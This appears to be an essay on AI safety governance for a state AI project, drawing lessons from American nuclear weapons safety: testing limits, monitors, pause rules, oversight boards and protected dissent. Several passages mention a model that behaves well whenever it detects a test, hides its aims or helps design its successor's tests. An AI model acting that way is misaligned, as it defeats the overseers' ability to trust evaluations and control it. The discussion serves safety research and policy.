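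American nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a central state project, and they offer evidence for both sides. The government could stop a dangerous practice when it wanted to, as it did when it ended armed airborne alert in 1968. But nearly half the stockpile still lacked modern electrical safety in 1990, even though the government had no commercial rival. A newspaper report may have hastened the removal of the SRAM-A missile from alert bombers, and a more secret program would not have faced that pressure.

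A state project would also need the experts who now work for companies. The Pentagon's Responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten positions, so the Pentagon would have to recruit much better than it does now. Belfield's partnership would partly avoid this problem by including the companies.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under both a US national project and lightly regulated private development. They judge that a national project would lower the risk of misuse from high to low but raise the risk of war from medium to high. If they are right, the choice between a state and a company matters less for loss of control than for misuse and war.

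### Are the older standards stricter?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025), researchers at AI Now, question whether AI companies should set safety standards at all. They argue that nuclear and defense engineers established much stricter limits on risk during the Cold War, and that the AI industry is using a supposed race with China to replace those limits with weaker ones. They say the industry has kept terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but changed their meanings, so the terms no longer require the same proof.

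The older limits were strict. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, each person's risk is about 1% a year, or 10,000 deaths a year per million people, which is 100 times Starr's limit. Hubinger thinks the chance is higher than 10%, though Khlaaf and West consider existential risk speculative and wouldn't rely on his estimate. Still, some of the industry's own experts seem to be working on a technology they believe is far more dangerous than nuclear engineers would accept.

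But strict limits don't guarantee compliance. Walske's one-in-a-million limit was 22 years old when the Drell panel found that many weapons still lacked ENDS. Khlaaf and West credit democratic deliberation for most American safety limits, but Walske set this one in a letter to another agency.

The limits are also difficult to apply to a large AI model. Sandia's engineers could make warhead safety depend on a few parts they understood well, but nobody yet knows how to do the same inside a large model. Khlaaf and West insist that AI in military systems meet the established limits anyway, which would rule out many current uses. This is a sensible rule for weapons and close to the burden of proof that the Drell panel wanted, but it gives less guidance on a model that designs its successor and never becomes part of a weapon.

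The claim that AI companies are diluting military standards is only partly convincing for 2026. Hegseth and his officials ordered much of the push for speed themselves, and in the dispute over Claude, Anthropic argued that its models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

### Buying a company's safety work

Defense organizations mostly buy AI from private AI companies, so state and private projects aren't entirely separate alternatives. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses but reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. If a supplier has done too little to find misalignment, the military gets the model with any remaining faults.

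A buyer can reduce this risk by running its own tests. Suppose a company's tests catch 80% of serious faults, and the military's own tests catch half of the rest. Together, the tests would miss 10% of serious faults, compared with 20% if the military only repeated the company's tests.

Dividing the work can also leave each side without information that the other has. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Amodei was asked about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he didn't know how the system had been used, but maintained that the use had not crossed the company's red lines because a person made the final decision. Companies, in turn, tell military buyers little about how they built the models. Each side can then wait for the other to act, as with nuclear warheads.

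## Which lessons from nuclear weapons carry over to self-improving AI?

Nuclear weapons offer better lessons about who should have power over safety than about how to engineer it. Nobody can yet make an AI model's safety depend on a few well-understood parts, so a state AI project would have to rely more than a nuclear weapons program does on people who can find problems and stop the work.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such work object that AI is software, changes quickly, comes mostly from private companies and is hard to inspect. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) contends that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Hatz argues that the comparison can help even where the technologies differ, because finding out why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is useful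 in itself.

### How an AI model differs from a warhead

A warhead design stays much the same for decades, so engineers can set a limit on its failures, test against that limit and keep relying on the results. AI companies replace their models several times a year. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a claim about reliability only if they were run on the same version of the software. Frequent replacement therefore makes safety harder to establish. Self-improvement makes it harder still, because a model may have helped design both its successor and the tests for it.

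But replacing AI models quickly also makes faults easier to fix. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos laboratory, says that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. A developer can withdraw a faulty AI model within days if it has a safer one to replace it. Officials could defend leaving old warheads alone by saying that retrofits were slow and expensive, but that excuse is much weaker for AI. However, a quick update can give every user a new fault at once, and nobody can recall a model after a thief has copied its weights.

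Nuclear accidents were usually hard to miss, although Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes a 2008 fire in a Minuteman silo that nobody discovered for five days. Misalignment may leave no physical trace. The crashes in Spain and Greenland brought warhead safety to public attention, but an AI program might not have an accident that obvious until it has a very serious one. This difference makes neglect of AI safety more likely.

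Commanders have more reason to want steerable AI than they had to want locks on nuclear weapons, which might have disabled a weapon they needed. A system that does what its operators intend is both safer and more useful, so safety and readiness should conflict less. This is probably the most encouraging difference, but it may not be enough to prevent underinvestment. Enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS) hardly affected a warhead's performance, yet it took almost two decades to reach half the stockpile. And although commanders can see whether a model follows orders today, they can't see whether it would still follow them if it had much more access.

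American warheads came from government laboratories, whose engineers had the designs, while AI models come from companies. A government that depends on a seller for both the model and information about it is in a worse position to find faults than laboratories such as Sandia were, though it can change suppliers more easily than it can develop a new warhead. Generous and colleagues want closer partnerships with AI companies because security agencies lack the computing infrastructure and flexible purchasing rules they need to use the most powerful models for many important tasks. They also call rogue AI a blind spot in security doctrine, which assumes that threats come from people.

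The deepest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is how well engineers understand what they have made. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nuclear weapons rested on rigorous physics, while developers "grow" AI systems more than they design them. AI developers therefore depend more on testing, which is a poor way to show that something almost never happens.

### Why three million tests might not be enough

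The Department of Defense still applies Walske's one-in-a-million limit to warheads in accidents. Suppose officials set the same limit on the chance that an AI system will fail catastrophically during a single task. To be 95% confident that the system meets it, testers need *n* independent trials without a failure, where

(1 − 0.000001)^*n* ≤ 0.05.

As with warhead accidents, the answer is about three million. If the system fails once, the total rises to about 4.7 million.

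A developer could run three million trials of an AI model, whereas nobody could test the safety of nuclear weapons by crashing three million bombers. If each trial took an hour, 10,000 copies of the model running in parallel would finish in twelve and a half days. Reviewing the results at five minutes each would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of work for one person.

Even then, the result would hold only if the trials were independent and resembled real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that software may pass a long series of tests because they all happened to be "easy". A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would pass all three million trials but could still be dangerous. The count also restarts from zero when the developer releases the next version.

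Aircraft software engineers ran into the same problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a single failure, and those running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Fixing faults as they appeared did not help enough, because the rarest ones took too long to find.

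Newer methods get more information from fewer tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured how likely individual queries were to produce a bad answer, and used the highest probabilities to forecast the results of up to a thousand times as many queries. This could reveal many rare faults before a model's release. It would help less with behavior that a model suppresses completely during tests, because there would be no pattern to extrapolate.

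*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for deciding when to stop testing. Testers estimate the largest plausible chance that the next task will reveal a new kind of failure, and can stop when that chance falls below a limit they have chosen. The basic method assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of real use and that someone can recognize a failure. An extension allows for known differences between the tests and real use. Neither version would catch a hidden aim if the AI's behavior looked like success.

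### What nuclear engineers relied on instead

To meet a one-in-a-million limit, Sandia's engineers relied on two barriers that each had to meet a limit of one in a thousand, instead of trying to prove the full limit by testing whole warheads. By the same formula, that takes about 3,000 trials per barrier, or roughly 6,000 in all instead of three million, provided that the barriers fail independently.

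Weaver, a Sandia engineer, names four principles behind this design: isolation, incompatibility, inoperability, and independence. Barriers isolate the parts that could set off the warhead, the arming signal is unlike anything an accident would produce, an essential part stops working before the barriers fail, and the barriers don't depend on one another. The warhead doesn't store the arming signal, and a wrong signal permanently locks the switch. But in *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996), the Department of Defense conceded that nobody had extensively tested combinations of accident conditions, such as a crash followed by a fire, so the services also relied on analysis.

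A state AI project could apply these principles to the controls around a model, if not to the model itself. Isolation would mean running the model on computers with no outside connection. For incompatibility, a new training run could require a code that two people hold and the model never sees. For inoperability, the model's access could expire whenever its monitoring stopped.

These controls would be worth having, but they suit a warhead better than a self-improving AI. A warhead can sit inert until it is retired, whereas the AI has to read code, run experiments and use large amounts of computing power every day. Each permission it needs for this work weakens its isolation.

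Independence is also harder to achieve with software. Butler and Finelli argue that engineers can't assume that separately written programs will fail independently, and that proving independence by experiment takes as many tests as proving the whole system safe. Two AI monitors that learned from similar data might miss the same deception. An AI monitor and a human approval rule are more likely to fail in different ways, unless the person approving relies on the monitor's report.

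### Existing proposals for a state project

The most detailed plan for safety inside a government AI project comes from Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She takes no position on whether the United States should start such a project. She proposes seven features, most of which have precedents:

| Feature | What it would do | A precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Information channels | Carry warnings and dissent to leaders | Nuclear Regulatory Commission's dissent process |
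| Pause rules | Let technical staff halt a training run | Toyota's cord for stopping the assembly line |
| Board with binding powers | Approve or block major steps | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which only advises |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Check the safety work and estimate the danger | Special inspectors general |
| Intelligence and planning | Track rivals and prepare for crises | Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment |
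| Verification project | Develop ways to check compliance with treaties | A US–Soviet nuclear monitoring experiment in 1988 |
| Plan for automated research | Limit AI's authority and how much it speeds up research | No close precedent |

Several of these features resemble the arrangements that helped get safety work done in the nuclear programs. Those precedents also suggest what could go wrong with them.

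### A separate laboratory

Sandia could argue for safer warheads partly because it did not belong to the armed services that used them. An AI counterpart would need access to every model in the project, its own computing power, and a legal duty to send its objections to the president and Congress. The forum post *Independent AGI Safety Companies* proposes a similar arrangement, in which governments would fund companies that work only on safety and build no advanced AI.

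If such a laboratory employed 200 people at $500,000 each, it would cost $100 million a year, not counting computing power. That is ten times the budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing center, but small for a defense program. Finding 200 qualified people whom the builders had not already hired would be harder than funding the laboratory.

A laboratory that builds nothing may also lose its skills. Weaver reports that American laboratories stopped designing new weapons in the early 1990s and lost much of their experience before work began on the W76-1 warhead in the mid-2000s. The new engineers had to work out why their predecessors made particular choices. Sandia pays for some long-term safety research with money separate from its weapon programs, because no program manager wants to pay for it alone. An AI project could similarly reserve part of its budget for safety research and forbid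 program managers to spend it on anything else.

A separate laboratory can also be right and still fail, as Sandia did when it couldn't make the Pentagon fix old warheads.

### A numerical standard

A failure limit for AI has to specify whether it applies per decision or per year. Anthropic's automated system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. At one serious failure per million decisions, there would be more than a thousand serious failures in that month. Limiting the chance of any serious failure to one in a million per year would be far stricter.

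Officials could set a standard for a safeguard more easily than for a whole model. They might require a monitor to catch at least 999 of every 1,000 acts of sabotage that testers plant. If the monitor caught about 3,000 planted acts without a miss, testers could be 95% confident that it met the standard, at least for the kinds of sabotage they had thought of. For comparison, Khlaaf and West reproduce a common engineering scale on which a safety function in the strictest class fails at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

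Khlaaf and West also argue that elected representatives and regulators should decide how much risk is acceptable, and that technologists should only estimate the risk. This makes sense for a danger that falls mostly on the public. But in a secret project, very few elected officials would know enough to decide.

Meeting a safety standard could be far harder than writing one. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. She concedes that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Leaders who refused to pause could keep the standard on paper but accept weaker evidence. Nuclear contractors did something similar when they produced tiny accident probabilities without the data to support them.

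### Orders from the president or Congress

President Kennedy's order to put coded locks on nuclear weapons was funded quickly, but some weapons in Europe still lacked the locks 14 years later. An order on AI safety would therefore need a named official responsible for carrying it out and regular inspections, as well as funding. Congress could also require agencies to notify it whenever they waive the order's requirements, as one proposed provision would for autonomous weapons.

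Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a civilian board of technical experts that can block training runs and deployments. The existing board for nuclear weapons facilities is weaker, since the energy secretary must respond to its recommendations but can reject them. She would limit the new board to technical safety so that it would not also decide how the country uses its AI. That limit would be hard to maintain, because members who feared a rival might accept more risk without saying so.

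For AI generally, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes strengthening the Commerce Department's center as the main federal institution for safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a weakness in a framework that would require the center to evaluate models before release. The center could not block a model, and developers could release one if the evaluation missed its deadline, so an understaffed center would approve models by default.

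Congress could reverse that default so that no model went into use without approval. This would give the project's leaders a reason to fund the evaluators properly, but a slow office could then delay useful, harmless systems. Laws also take a long time to amend, and a list of dangerous capabilities might be out of date within a year.

### A director who can stop work

An AI director with an eight-year term, like that of the director of Naval Reactors, would need control over the project's computing power, since no one can train a large model without it. Such a long term would protect a cautious director from impatient superiors, but it would equally protect one who cared only about speed.

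Stopping work would be expensive. If a project spent $10 billion a year on computing power, an idle hour would cost about $1.1 million and two idle weeks about $380 million. The loss would be smaller if the project could use the machines for other work, as OpenAI largely did when it restricted its Astra model.

Hastings-Woodhouse would give more people the power to stop work. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by telling one designated person, who would have no contact with the model, so the model could not influence them. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the final say. The president could also order a halt. A saboteur could raise false alarms, but ten one-hour halts a year would cost only about $11 million at the rate above. A supermajority of the board would also have to approve four steps: starting a training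 run, moving from initial training to later training, using the model inside the project, and giving it more access.

Her plan for automated research deals most directly with self-improvement. If AI made development 30 times as fast, she reasons, people might need 30 times as many hours to oversee it. A project with 100 reviewers would then need 3,000. She therefore wants a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the work. Such a limit would sacrifice speed, which would be a main reason for using AI. It would also be difficult to enforce, since even METR could only roughly estimate the speed-up at Anthropic.

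### Protected dissent

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal process for dissent, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, for people in the position of Bob Peurifoy, who campaigned for safer warheads at Sandia. A panel of three, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, would hear the complaint and try to resolve it. The dissenter could remain anonymous by having a surrogate present the case, and could appeal.

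She would also create an emergency channel modeled on the one American intelligence agencies use for urgent warnings. In its first year, the agencies' channel cut the time needed to get critical intelligence to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

The process would take up experts' time and might increase the risk of leaks, but it would probably be the least burdensome of these arrangements. Legal protection for the people who use it is uncertain, because existing law covers contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger", which is difficult to prove for an AI system that has not yet done any harm. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Anonymity could still fail in a secret program where only five people knew about a problem, and agencies have sometimes retaliated against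 dissenters even where their rules forbid it.

### Keeping the option to slow down

None of these arrangements would do much if the project's leaders believed a rival was about to overtake them. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their haste on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. She would therefore separate the people who track foreign AI from the project's own builders, who have a reason to exaggerate the threat. The separation might not help much if both groups reported to a leader who wanted to race.

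Barnett and Scher warn that a national project would probably alarm other countries. But they also think it could make a halt simpler, because there would be fewer developers to coordinate and the project could switch to building the technology to enforce it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favors an international project, partly because a monopoly could reduce racing. It also lists drawbacks of centralization, including abuse of power and less innovation.

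Any agreement to slow down would require a way to check that others were complying. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests researching how to do this at a national laboratory, possibly Sandia, and outside the secret project so that other countries could take part. She cites an estimate that convincing prototypes of chips that enforce agreed rules would take about 18 months of concerted work. A government that started only in a crisis would probably get them too late to use in the negotiations.
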